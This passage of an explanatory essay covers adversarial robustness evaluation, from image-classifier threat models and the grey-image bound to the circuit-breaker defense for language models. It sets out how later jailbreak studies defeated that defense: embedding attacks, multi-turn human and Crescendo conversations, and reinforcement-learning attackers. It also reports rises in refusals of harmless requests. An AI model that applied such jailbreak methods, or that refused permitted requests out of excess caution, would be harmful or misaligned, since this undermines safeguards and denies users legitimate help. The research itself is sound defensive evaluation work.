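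These attacks far exceeded the budget of 0.3, so they don't refute the claim by Mądry and colleagues. But they show how little we can infer from that claim about an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable.

Carlini and colleagues accept that real attackers seldom limit themselves to small changes to an input, but they defend the small-change threat model as a well-defined problem on which to develop strong defenses. They add that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. In a conference talk on their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues described the small-change definition of adversarial examples as "Not complete. Easy to formalize." They described the broader definition, inputs crafted to fool a network, as correct but hard to formalize.

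Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also argue for studying formally defined problems. A fixed limit on changes to an input let researchers compare attacks and defenses numerically, and robustness to small changes was necessary but not sufficient for general robustness. They argue that researchers who can't make progress on a carefully defined problem have little hope of making progress on a vaguer one.

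The "necessary condition" argument works only if the realistic attacker can do everything that an attacker limited to small changes can. Someone who can alter an image freely can also alter it slightly. But the standard tests give the attacker the model's weights, which a spammer usually lacks, so a defense that fails such a test might still stop spammers.

Gilmer and colleagues also point out that Goodfellow and others had introduced small changes as a toy problem, hoping its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best methods trained directly for the ℓp measure, and they didn't seem to help under other threat models. So although robustness to small changes was a good measure of progress on the toy problem, it was a poor reason to call a real system secure.

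### Testing a narrowed claim

Mądry and colleagues stated their limits before anyone attacked the defense. Researchers who narrow a claim after an attack breaks their defense can still test the narrower claim properly. Suppose a CIFAR-10 defense claimed 70% accuracy against white-box attackers and failed. Its developers might then claim 70% against attackers who don't have the weights and can send at most 10,000 queries per image.

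A testable claim specifies the attacker in advance. Athalye and colleagues suggest that a complete claim state the accuracy, distance measure, budget and attacker's access in a single sentence. The researchers in the example would also have to say whether each query returns full scores or only a label, and whether the attacker knows the architecture and training data. They should publish the exact code and keep the model unchanged. Otherwise they could respond to another break by saying, as Kannan and colleagues did, that the attack tested a different model.

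If the defense relies on a secret, its authors also have to show that queries don't reveal it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a fixed random vector that a defender adds to the network's output scores. An attacker could work out the vector by comparing the returned scores with the expected ones.

A claim that covers only attackers without the model's weights needs a new attack that works within that limit. The attack that broke the white-box claim may need the weights, so repeating it would not test the narrower claim. An attacker without the weights can estimate gradients from small differences in the model's scores, search using only the final label, or transfer adversarial examples from a close copy of the defended model.

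A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness if the attack is poor. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best gradient-free attacks did badly against models that use randomness. So if the defense in the example adds noise, it might survive 10,000 queries just because no one has developed a good query attack on noisy models yet. An evaluator can check a new attack by trying it on a defense that others have already broken, or on a model with a deliberate flaw. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new defense means little.

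Athalye and colleagues said in their talk that evaluators should try, and fail, to show that the defense is wrong. Authors who have just narrowed a claim want the defense to hold up, so it helps if somebody else designs the attack.

An evaluator should compare the defense with an undefended model, because undefended models also do better as the limits on the attacker get tighter. If the undefended network in the example keeps 66% accuracy against attackers with 10,000 queries, the claim of 70% may be true, but the defense adds only four percentage points. The evaluator should also compare the two models' accuracy without an attack, because a gain of four points under attack may not be worth a loss of five on ordinary images.

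When a defense combines several methods, each method needs to be tested separately. Otherwise the combination can seem reasonably effective even though one method works better alone, as adversarial training did without thermometer encoding.

Readers can check a robustness claim for impossible numbers, because robust accuracy can't fall when the attacker has fewer options. Gilmer and colleagues call a reported violation of this rule a "hardness inversion", such as when a defense seems to do better against attackers who accept any wrong label than against those who need a particular one. The five warning signs from 2018 include several cases of the same kind.

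### The grey-image bound

Some results are impossible whatever the defense does. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and that an attacker may change each one by up to 0.5. For every pixel value xᵢ,

|xᵢ − 0.5| ≤ 0.5

The attacker can therefore turn every image into the same grey one, with all its values at 0.5. With ten equally common classes, a deterministic classifier then gets exactly one image in ten right, because it gives them all the same label. A randomized classifier does no better on average, because any label it picks has a one in ten chance of being correct.

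Robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under any one permitted attack, so it is at most 10% at this budget. (The digits in MNIST's test set are not quite equally common. The most frequent is 1, which makes up 11.35% of the set, so that is the exact limit there.)

In his critique of Sabre, Carlini points to a figure reporting more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, about six times what is possible. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey, which leaves Sabre with no information about the original digit. A reviewer could have rejected the figure without running any code or understanding the defense.

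The bound shows only that Sabre's evaluation had missed an attack that works. Carlini still needed his corrected attack to measure how robust Sabre was.

Mądry and colleagues had already used this argument in 2017 to question a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Carlini also describes a defense from the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy whose evaluation let attackers change each pixel value by up to 2.5, although the values ran only from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 1 can replace any image with any other, but the paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time.

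Results reported at smaller budgets can also be impossible, depending on the images. If two images from different classes differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. An attacker can turn either one into this halfway image, and the classifier can't label it correctly for both. At a budget of 0.5, every pair of images is close enough for this to work, but at 0.031 there may be no such pair. Most false claims are about budgets where no such argument applies, so only a good attack can expose them.

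The grey-image bound also assumes that the classifier must label every image. A detector could reject the grey image every time, and its authors might count each rejection as a success. They would then have to report how many ordinary images the detector rejects.

### Standard benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

For image classifiers, researchers have automated part of this testing. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, needs no adjustment for each model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to compare classifiers on the same images, distance measures, and perturbation budgets. Researchers who submit a model therefore can't choose a weaker attacker after seeing their results.

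A high rank on such a leaderboard still doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a fixed set of attacks can't replace an attack designed for that model.

In a 2026 ICML position paper, Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓp changes as largely unsolved after a decade of research, and say many evaluations still lack rigour. They think language models make matters worse. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the input was, so there is no natural limit on how much an attacker may change a prompt, and researchers have mostly avoided setting an artificial one.

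## What did the circuit-breaker paper claim for language models?

Prompts have no natural perturbation budget, so Zou, Phan and colleagues built their defense into the language model itself in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They trained the model to disrupt the activations behind a harmful answer, however the request is worded. They called this approach circuit breaking and its main version representation rerouting. The paper appeared in June 2024, a revised version and the code followed in July, and NeurIPS published the paper later that year.

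### Why not just train the model to refuse?

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually train it on refusals of harmful requests, so that a refusal becomes the most likely reply. The model can still write the harmful answer, so an attacker only has to make that answer more likely than a refusal, for example by disguising the request or by supplying the first few words of a compliant reply.

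Developers have also used adversarial training on language models. R2D2, for example, is a version of Mistral-7B trained against one automated attack called GCG. Zou and colleagues found that this training gave limited protection against other kinds of attack.

Zou and colleagues reasoned that different attacks use different prompts to get the same results. To write instructions for making a weapon, the model presumably has to represent those instructions internally, whichever attack is used. If training disrupts that representation, the choice of attack should no longer matter, so they called the method "attack-agnostic". This holds only if an attacker can't get a harmful answer through activations unlike the ones that training disrupted. Nobody can yet specify mathematically which activations are harmful, so only experiments can test this assumption.

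### Representation rerouting, step by step

Training starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other gets small sets of extra trainable weights in its early and middle layers. Zou and colleagues compare the two copies' activations at layers 10 and 20 as both process the same text.

The text comes from two datasets. The harmful set contains harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety training. Zou and colleagues removed any example whose wording closely overlapped with the requests in their main test. The retain set contains text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B, a Meta model that already had refusal training, they added refusals of harmful requests to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing such requests.

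Let r(x) be the frozen copy's activations for text x, and r'(x) those of the copy in training. For a harmful text xₛ and a retain text xᵣ, the two losses are

Lₛ = ReLU(cos(r(xₛ), r'(xₛ)))
Lᵣ = ‖r(xᵣ) − r'(xᵣ)‖₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the frozen copy produced (1, 0). At first the copy being trained produces the same pair, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training changes the pair to (1, 1), the loss falls to 0.71. At (0, 1), which is at a right angle to the original, the loss is 0. At (−1, 1) the cosine is negative, but the ReLU keeps the loss at 0. Training therefore pushes harmful activations at least a right angle away from their original direction, but this loss doesn't determine which new direction they take.

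The retain loss is the straight-line distance between the two copies' activations. It is zero only if the activations match in both direction and length.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, cₛLₛ + cᵣLᵣ, and the weights change with the step number t out of a total of T:

cₛ = α(1 − t/2T)
cᵣ = αt/2T

Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, with α at 10 for Llama-3-8B and 5 for Mistral-7B.

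| Point in training | cₛ | cᵣ | Llama-3-8B (cₛ, cᵣ) | Mistral-7B (cₛ, cᵣ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (t = 0) | α | 0 | 10, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Middle (t = 75) | 0.75α | 0.25α | 7.5, 2.5 | 3.75, 1.25 |
| End (t = 150) | 0.5α | 0.5α | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The retain loss needs no weight at the start because the copies of the model are still identical. As rerouting changes the model, its ordinary abilities are more at risk, so the weight on the retain loss grows until it equals the weight on rerouting. The whole procedure took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

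The paper compared its full method with versions that changed or left out parts of it. On Llama-3-8B, the full method had an average attack success rate of 2.5% over six tests. The rate was 9.7% when training pushed harmful activations toward random directions instead of just away from their original direction, and two other versions of the loss failed to train. Removing refusals from the retain set lowered the rate to 0.6% but weakened the model's general abilities, so the full method is a compromise between robustness and usefulness.

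The rerouted model often starts a harmful answer under attack and then switches to meaningless text. It can also react before it writes anything. When Zou and colleagues supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, the model's activations at layer 10 and beyond changed sharply while it was still reading those words.

### Results against nine attacks

The main test used HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with an automatic judge that labels whether each answer complies. Zou and colleagues also checked the labels by hand. They tried plain requests and nine attacks. The table shows success rates for plain requests and five of the attacks, along with the average over all ten.

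| Attack | What the attacker needs | Llama-3-8B, before and after | Mistral-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | queries | 12.4% → 1.2% | 57.8% → 4.9% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | queries | 8.3% → 0.0% | 77.4% → 6.8% |
| Translation into six languages | queries | 19.3% → 3.5% | 34.1% → 7.3% |
| TAP-Transfer (prompts developed on another model) | queries | 17.4% → 2.1% | 85.8% → 17.5% |
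| GCG (uses gradients to choose extra tokens) | weights | 44.5% → 2.5% | 88.7% → 11.2% |
| Input embedding (optimizes the numbers that represent tokens) | weights and control of the model's numerical input | 80.4% → 9.6% | 92.1% → 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | | 38.1% → 3.8% | 76.7% → 9.8% |

Of the other four attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN use automated search to find jailbreak prompts. Prefilling supplies the start of the model's answer, and the last attack changes the model's internal activations while it runs.

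These reductions are large, at 90% for Llama-3-8B and 87% for Mistral-7B. But an attacker can choose the best attack instead of an average one, and TAP-Transfer succeeded on 17.5% of requests to the rerouted Mistral model. Rerouting was also not always the best defense. Translated requests succeeded 4.7% of the time against the R2D2 version of the same model, compared with 7.3% against the rerouted version.

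In the Mistral results, an attack that doesn't use the model's weights beat two that do, which Athalye and colleagues listed as a warning sign in 2018. TAP-Transfer had been the weakest of the three attacks before rerouting, but afterwards it beat both GCG and the embedding attack. An attacker who can supply embeddings could also have typed the TAP-Transfer prompts, so the embedding attack's 15.7% success rate understates what that attacker can achieve. The sign is less telling here than for images, because gradient searches over text are often weak and a reworded request may exploit something outside their scope. It was still a reason to try a stronger embedding attack, and Schwinn and Geisler (2024) soon reached a 100% success rate with one in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

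None of the nine attacks was designed to counter rerouting. Some adjusted their prompts to the defended model, but their objectives were the same as against any other model. For example, the embedding attack was designed to make the model begin with an agreeable reply. An attacker who knew the training loss might try to keep the activations close to their original direction, but this attack wasn't designed to do that.

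### The effect on ordinary use

Zou and colleagues reported that scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%. The average score on six knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3-8B and stayed at 65.4 for Mistral-7B, while R2D2 scored 61.2. Scores on individual tests changed more, with both rerouted models losing about two points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

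The rerouted models also refused more ordinary requests. In a sample of 500 non-toxic requests from real conversations, refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B. Zou and colleagues point out that R2D2 refused 10.6% and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, 20.6%. The increases are modest by comparison, but their claim that the method works "without sacrificing utility" is too strong. If nearly all of a company's users are honest, they may notice Llama's four extra refusals per hundred requests more than any other effect of the defense.

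### Images and agents

Zou and colleagues also rerouted a version of Mistral-7B that accepts images. They attacked it with 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel value by up to 32 brightness levels, four times the usual limit in attacks on image classifiers. On 133 pairs of harmful prompts and images, the attack succeeded 91.0% of the time against the original model and 14.3% against the rerouted one. When the original model was instructed to refuse unsafe requests, the attack succeeded 96.2% of the time.

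In their abstract, Zou and colleagues contrast this result with image recognition, where robustness "remains an open challenge", and say that the rerouted system can "reliably withstand" such attacks. One attack in seven still succeeded, so "reliably" is generous. The two tasks also have different goals. An image classifier must correctly label every altered image, whereas the rerouted model only has to avoid a harmful answer, so meaningless text counts as a success for the defense. They acknowledge that their method wouldn't protect a model used as a classifier, because no class label is harmful in itself.

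Zou and colleagues third tested AI agents, models that can act through software such as an email program. They wrote 100 requests for harmful actions and sometimes forced the model to begin its reply by naming the function that would carry out the action. When forced this way, Llama-3-8B complied with 82% of requests before rerouting and 14% afterwards. Its score on a test of ordinary function calls rose slightly after rerouting, from 74.8 to 76.0. They suggested that circuit breakers might also reduce power-seeking or dishonesty, but didn't test either.

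### Would a simple detector do as well?

Rerouting changes the model's activations, but a defender could instead monitor them for signs of harm without changing them. In the July 2024 version, Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with a probe, a simple linear classifier trained to tell activations on harmful text from activations on retain text. If the probe flagged any token of an answer, the system stopped and gave a refusal instead. The researchers set the probe's sensitivity to stop about as many ordinary requests as rerouting did.

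| Attack | Llama-3-8B, probe | Llama-3-8B, rerouting | Mistral-7B, probe | Mistral-7B, rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 1.2% | 17.9% | 4.9% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 2.1% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| TAP-Transfer | 6.6% | 2.1% | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| GCG | 10.0% | 2.5% | 18.0% | 11.2% |
| Input embedding | 13.7% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 15.7% |

Rerouting did better in every row, though on Mistral-7B the difference was less than a percentage point for two of the attacks. Before Zou and colleagues added this experiment, a critic had publicly estimated a 70% chance that a good probe would match rerouting. After working with the released code, the critic conceded that the prediction had been wrong for simple linear probes, but still expected a probe tuned as carefully as rerouting to match it.

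GCG and the embedding attack used gradients from the language model in this experiment, but they weren't designed to lower the probe's score. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker adversarial setting, yet they attribute the probe's robustness largely to its monitoring of activations throughout the answer. The experiment can't establish that, since the probe may have caught the attacks only because they weren't designed to evade it. Many detectors of adversarial images seemed effective for the same reason until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against them.

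The limit doesn't undermine rerouting's lead over the probe in these tests. Rerouting is built into the model, so the gradient attacks had to work against the defense itself, and it did better despite this harder test. Attacks designed for each defense could raise both sets of figures, however, and the comparison doesn't show which would rise further. Developers have since found probes attractive because they need little computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes added almost no computation and detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

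### How far did the claims reach?

Zou and colleagues use their most ambitious wording in the conclusion, where they say that circuit breakers make models "intrinsically safer and robust to unseen adversarial attacks". They also describe the method as a move away from the cat-and-mouse contest between attackers and defenders.

The nine attacks were "unseen" in that the training didn't use them, and the results are good evidence of robustness to attacks of that kind. But "unseen" could also describe an attack that somebody invents later, after studying circuit breakers. The paper doesn't test any such attacks, although they make up most of the contest between attackers and defenders.

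Resisting new attacks is also different from resisting requests for new kinds of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained models on one category of harm and tested them on others, protection depended largely on how similar the categories were. A model trained on a broad category, such as illegal activities, was better protected against other harms than one trained only on cybercrime. Rerouting may therefore work for many ways of asking about a subject in the harmful training set, but less well for subjects the set leaves out.

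The paper's limitations section narrows the claim to attackers who want content that a model "should *never* produce", and to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and gets one answer. Both restrictions were already in the first version, from June 2024, so Zou and colleagues didn't add them in response to a break. The abstract specifies harmful output but doesn't mention single-turn conversations, so someone who read only the abstract would not have learned the full limits, as with the denoiser of Liao and colleagues.

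The restriction to harmful content follows from the method, which can disrupt only the kinds of content in its harmful set. The restriction to single turns is harder to reconcile with the reasoning behind the method. A user who works toward a forbidden request over several messages wants the same content as one who asks outright, and the model would still have to represent that content before writing it. If the method were fully attack-agnostic, the number of messages shouldn't matter. A successful attack over several turns would therefore not contradict the claim in the limitations section, but it would be evidence against the explanation of why circuit breakers work.

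One of the paper's authors also played down the broader reading in an online discussion soon after the first release. He wrote that the team had never claimed to have eliminated jailbreaks, and that they had found one by hand after about a week of trying. He did think jailbreaking had become harder.

Their position on embedding attacks is less clear. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before the first layer. Someone who types text can produce only the embeddings that belong to tokens in the model's vocabulary, whereas an embedding attacker can supply any numbers at all. Let e(a) be the embeddings of a sequence a of S extra tokens, let d be the length of each list, and let p be the probability of a harmful answer. Then

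max over a of p(e(a)) ≤ max over A in ℝ^(S×d) of p(A)

The best embedding attack is at least as strong as the best choice of extra tokens of the same length. In the July 2024 version, Zou and colleagues therefore call embedding attacks "proxies for worst-case assumptions" about what an attacker can do, and in a table caption they call the embedding attack an unrealistically strong threat model.

These descriptions are compatible, because a defense that survived an unrealistically strong attacker would also survive realistic ones. But that inference requires the defense to survive the best possible embedding attack, and Zou and colleagues had measured the success of only one. Mądry and colleagues ran their image attack from 100,000 starting points to check that it came close to the maximum. Without a similar check, a 9.6% success rate for one embedding attack doesn't set an upper limit on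 how often a better embedding attack, or a typed one, could succeed.

The two descriptions also make it easy to treat a low success rate on a test as evidence about the worst case, but to blame a high one on the same test on an unrealistic attacker. Both descriptions appear in one version, so neither replaced the other, and Zou and colleagues kept the phrase about worst-case assumptions in the NeurIPS version. A stronger embedding attack therefore bears directly on their argument for robustness, even if no chatbot user could carry it out.

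Whether the embedding attacker is realistic depends on how people access the model. A company that accepts only text can rule out such attacks, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can supply whatever embeddings they like. Zou and colleagues tested their method on models with public weights. An attacker could instead download the original Llama-3-8B, which has no circuit breakers.

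## How did circuit breakers and similar defenses fare in later tests?

Other researchers began testing circuit breakers in July 2024, within days of the code's release. Some gave the attacker access to the model's weights, and others limited it to what a chatbot user can do.

### A stronger embedding attack

Schwinn and Geisler thought the published success rates for embedding attacks, 9.6% against the rerouted Llama-3-8B and 15.7% against the rerouted Mistral-7B, looked too low. Zou and colleagues had let the attacker change the embeddings by any amount, and on image classifiers an attack without a limit should always succeed. Schwinn and Geisler acknowledged that this might not apply directly to language models. Their improved attack succeeded 100% of the time against both models.

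The new result undermines the use of embedding attacks as a stand-in for the worst case. If the best embedding attack had rarely succeeded, typed attacks would rarely have succeeded either. But a 100% success rate for embedding attacks is compatible with any success rate for typed attacks, which only separate tests can measure.

Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100% success rate against ordinary models without circuit breakers, so the success rates alone don't show whether circuit breakers make a model harder to attack. That would require measuring how much effort each attack takes. They called the embedding attacker unrealistic for proprietary systems, whose users can send only text. Their result therefore contradicts robustness claims about models with public weights, but not claims limited to proprietary systems.

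### Attacks that produce ordinary text

In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) used the model's weights to find attack prompts that anyone could then type. Many automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin its answer with a particular agreeable phrase. Thompson and Sklar changed that phrase and reported "moderate" vulnerability. They reported "high" vulnerability to an attack that used the model's internal activations to choose the prompt's words, even when the prompt had to read as fluent text. They gave no success rates for either attack.

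A critic objected in the comments that *Breaking Circuit Breakers* chose its new phrase using a single example and then tested it on the same example. One of the authors replied that it was only the fourth phrase they had tried. A single success refutes a claim that no attack works, but it is weak evidence of how often attacks work. The critic wanted to know how much extra work circuit breakers made for an attacker, and would have considered it a very strong result if attackers needed four times as many runs per success. The author thought that circuit breakers generalized better than most earlier defenses.

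Thompson and Sklar also found that circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests designed to look suspicious. Zou and colleagues had found a rise of only four percentage points on requests from real conversations. Both results can be right, because real users seldom write requests like those in OR-Bench. But some of the gain in resistance to attacks may have come from the model simply becoming more cautious, so a fair comparison would use an undefended model adjusted to refuse harmless requests equally often.

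Neither of these studies tested an attacker without the weights. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did so in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using reinforcement learning to train one language model to write prompts that would defeat another. They reported 100% success against circuit breakers on HarmBench. They gave the attacking model the method section of the circuit-breaker paper, so this was the kind of adaptive attack that the original evaluation lacked. The attack needed no gradients or activations, but its score included the probability that the defended model assigned to a chosen harmful answer, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

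Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations, but that claim probably failed too. Over five rounds, the attacking model wrote a candidate text, saw the reply and the score, and then wrote a new candidate. Only the best score counted. Each candidate got its own score, which suggests five separate single-turn attempts. Whether the defended model forgot the earlier candidates isn't specified in the description of the attack, and if it remembered them, the later rounds were multi-turn. Still, separate attempts are the more natural reading.

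The attacker could also make 160 attempts at each request, over 32 sessions of five rounds. A success rate after that many attempts can't refute a claim about one attempt, but Zou and colleagues had not limited the number of attempts, and some of their own attacks also refined a prompt over many steps.

Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defenses that train on examples of attacks, and they attribute the failures to training on a fixed set of attacks. This explanation fits circuit breakers poorly, because Zou and colleagues trained on none of the nine attacks they tested. Their defense relied on harmful answers producing similar activations under any attack, and tests with longer conversations let other researchers check this.

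### Human attackers in conversation

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers to attack the rerouted Llama-3-8B through a chat interface. The testers couldn't see the weights or output probabilities, or supply the beginning of the model's answer. They could send as many messages as they liked and choose among three levels of output randomness.

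For each of the study's 240 HarmBench requests, one tester had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer. If the tester only partly succeeded, a second tester started again without seeing the first attempt, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. An attack counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as an automatic judge, accepted it. GPT-4o rejected about one in nine of the attacks on circuit breakers that the reviewers had accepted, so the study probably undercounted successes.

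The testers succeeded on 51.7% of the requests, and successful attacks took 13.9 minutes on average. Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-turn attacks on the same requests. Two of the six used the model's weights. The best attack succeeded on 5.4% of the requests, and at least one of the six succeeded on 8.3%. These independent results support the original claim of robustness to existing single-turn attacks, but Li and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings and didn't adapt them to circuit breakers.

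The number of turns can't explain the whole difference between 8.3% and 51.7%. The testers were also people, who could adapt to each reply and had more freedom to try again. Across all the defenses in the HarmBench study, about 8% of successful attacks needed only one turn. Li and colleagues suggest limiting human testers to a single turn in future work, which would separate the effect of human skill from that of longer conversations.

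They also didn't report how often the same testers could jailbreak the original Llama-3-8B, so the 51.7% success rate shows that circuit breakers often failed, but not whether they made the model harder to jailbreak.

### Why conversations get past circuit breakers

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) compared the two models directly using Crescendo, an attack that begins with apparently harmless questions and gradually builds on the model's replies. One language model conducted the conversations and another judged the answers. The test included 20 attempts on each model for each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per attempt.

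The judge scored 54.2% of the attempts on the rerouted Llama-3-8B as successful, only slightly below the rate for the original model. That isn't an exact share of 200 attempts, so the final count may have been slightly different. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the automated judges' scores did not always match their own definition of success, so the exact rates are uncertain. The comparison between the two models may be more reliable than either rate if the judge made similar mistakes on both.

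Bullwinkel and colleagues' 54.2% is the share of attempts that succeeded, while Li and colleagues' 51.7% is the share of requests on which at least one accepted attempt succeeded, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If every attempt had an independent 54.2% chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.458³, or about 90%, of requests.

Because of the doubts about the judge, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand and used them to study the model's activations. They first trained a classifier to tell harmful text from harmless text using the rerouted model's activations at layer 20, one of the two layers where Zou and colleagues had applied their training losses. The examples, each a single request and answer, came from the datasets Zou and colleagues had used for rerouting. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on new examples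 of this kind.

They then took the final harmful answer from each conversation and varied how much of the conversation came before it. Suppose the answer has n tokens, and let rᵢ(k) be the activations at token i when the model has read the last k exchanges. If c is the classifier, the share of the answer that it labels harmful is

H(k) = (1/n) × Σ 1{c(rᵢ(k)) = harmful}

H(k) fell as k increased, usually with a sharp drop when the model read two exchanges instead of one. The harmful answer contains the same words for every k, so its activations did not depend only on its content. By the end of the conversation, they were closer to those of harmless text.

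This is evidence against the reasoning behind circuit breakers. Rerouting disrupted the activations that harmful answers produce after a direct request, but the same answers could produce different activations after a gradual conversation. The classifier was not trained on conversations, so its labels don't prove that the model represented the answers as harmless. This limitation makes little difference to the defense, because rerouting was trained on the same single-turn examples and may have failed in conversations for the same reason.

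Bullwinkel and colleagues also sent each conversation, including the model's earlier replies, as a single user message. The classifier's results were almost identical, and the attacks generally still worked. The researchers don't consider this a practical attack, because the attacker has to supply the model's side of the conversation. But it is a single-turn input, so it falls within the limits that Zou and colleagues had set. The important difference seems to be the text the model reads before the harmful request, regardless of how many messages that text is split across. The experiment used only five conversations, all chosen because the attacks in them had succeeded, so it can't show how often such inputs work.

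### Which claims did these tests refute?

The table compares four versions of the circuit-breaker claim with the results. The first three are claims of a low attack success rate, close to the original averages of 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and 9.8% for Mistral-7B, and the last is a claim only of improvement.

| Test | Any unseen attack | Single-turn attacks only | No access to weights or embeddings | Better than the undefended model at equal effort |
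|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and Geisler: embedding attack | refuted | refuted | not tested | both 100%, effort not compared |
| Thompson and Sklar: text found using the weights | counterexamples, but no rate | counterexamples, but no rate | not tested | not tested |
| Li and colleagues: human testers in conversation | refuted | mostly not tested | refuted | no figure for the undefended model |
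| Bullwinkel and colleagues: automated conversations | refuted | a few counterexamples | refuted | slightly better |
| Nasr and colleagues: reinforcement learning | refuted | probably refuted | refuted if the attacker can see probabilities | no comparison given |

Neither of the middle two restrictions is enough to save the claim, because an embedding attack needs only one turn and a multi-turn conversation can work without access to the weights. Supporters could combine the restrictions and claim robustness to single-turn attacks by someone who sees only the model's text. The strongest evidence for this narrower claim is that the four automated attacks Li and colleagues tried without the weights succeeded only 0.4% to 5.4% of the time. The conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues sent as single messages are evidence against it. None of the studies in the table tested the claim with an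 attack designed for exactly those limits. Nasr and colleagues' method comes closest, and an evaluator could rerun it with a score based only on the text of the answers.

The best-supported claim is that the rerouted model is more robust than the undefended one. Zou and colleagues found that most of the attacks they tried succeeded much less often against it, and it did slightly better even in the automated conversations.

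How much this matters depends on the attacker. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. A defense that lowers p from 40% to 10% raises the average from 2.5 attempts to ten. For a person who spends about 15 minutes on each attempt, the average time rises from about 40 minutes to two and a half hours, but a program can easily make the extra attempts. If p falls only from 60% to 54%, the average rises from 1.7 attempts to 1.9, which would hardly deter anyone.

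To test the claim properly, researchers would have to run the same adaptive attack on both models and plot the success rate against the number of attempts. They would also need to adjust the undefended model to refuse as many harmless requests as the rerouted one. The comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues comes closest, but it used an attack not adapted to circuit breakers.

### Latent adversarial training and other defenses

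Li and colleagues tested two related defenses, latent adversarial training and Cygnet, on the same 240 requests. Latent adversarial training changes a model's internal activations during training to cause as much harmful behaviour as possible, and teaches the model to behave safely despite those changes. Mądry and colleagues had applied the same idea to images. Cygnet is a commercial model that combines circuit breakers with other methods of control. Its developer, Gray Swan, also released the circuit-breaker code.

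| Defense | Best automated attack | At least one automated attack | Human testers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The automated results for Cygnet come from Zou and colleagues, who may have given the model different instructions, so they aren't directly comparable with its result against human attackers. Even so, nothing in the automated results suggested that people would break Cygnet more often than they would plain circuit breakers. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks therefore doesn't reliably predict which defense will do best against people.

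The human results don't establish a reliable ranking either. Different testers worked on different defenses, and their comments suggest that some had practised on circuit breakers and Cygnet before they attacked latent adversarial training. Some of the difference between 51.7% and 75.4% may come from that experience. One tester thought the model with latent adversarial training was only marginally harder to break than the normal Llama 3, and said that the same tactics worked on both. This is only one tester's impression, but the study has no other comparison with an undefended model.

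Cygnet also shows that a threat model can depend on the interface. On Gray Swan's website, a conversation ended as soon as the system detected harmful content. Li and colleagues used an API that let the conversation continue. To match the website, they counted only the 169 successes that came before the first detection. Including the 17 that came afterwards would have raised the success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%.

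Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues used 43 questions about biology that could be misused to test RMU, an unlearning method that changes the model's activations on hazardous text. Human testers recovered answers to more of these questions than the six automated attacks combined, by 25.6 percentage points. But they succeeded less often than they did against any of the defenses tested on HarmBench, even though they had no time limit for each question. Li and colleagues suspect that the testers' lack of expertise in biology held them back. A trained biologist might therefore do better, and we can't infer from this result how much knowledge RMU removed.

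Like adversarial training for image classifiers, latent adversarial training is limited by the kinds of change used in training. Its changes to activations have to represent those that human attackers can cause with words, and the attackers' 75.4% success rate suggests that they often don't.

Refusal-feature adversarial training is a simpler version of the same idea. During training, it removes the component of the activations associated with refusing, which imitates the effect of many jailbreaks, and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Neither Li and colleagues nor Nasr and colleagues tested it, but it could have the same weakness in multi-turn conversations if the model learns only from single requests.

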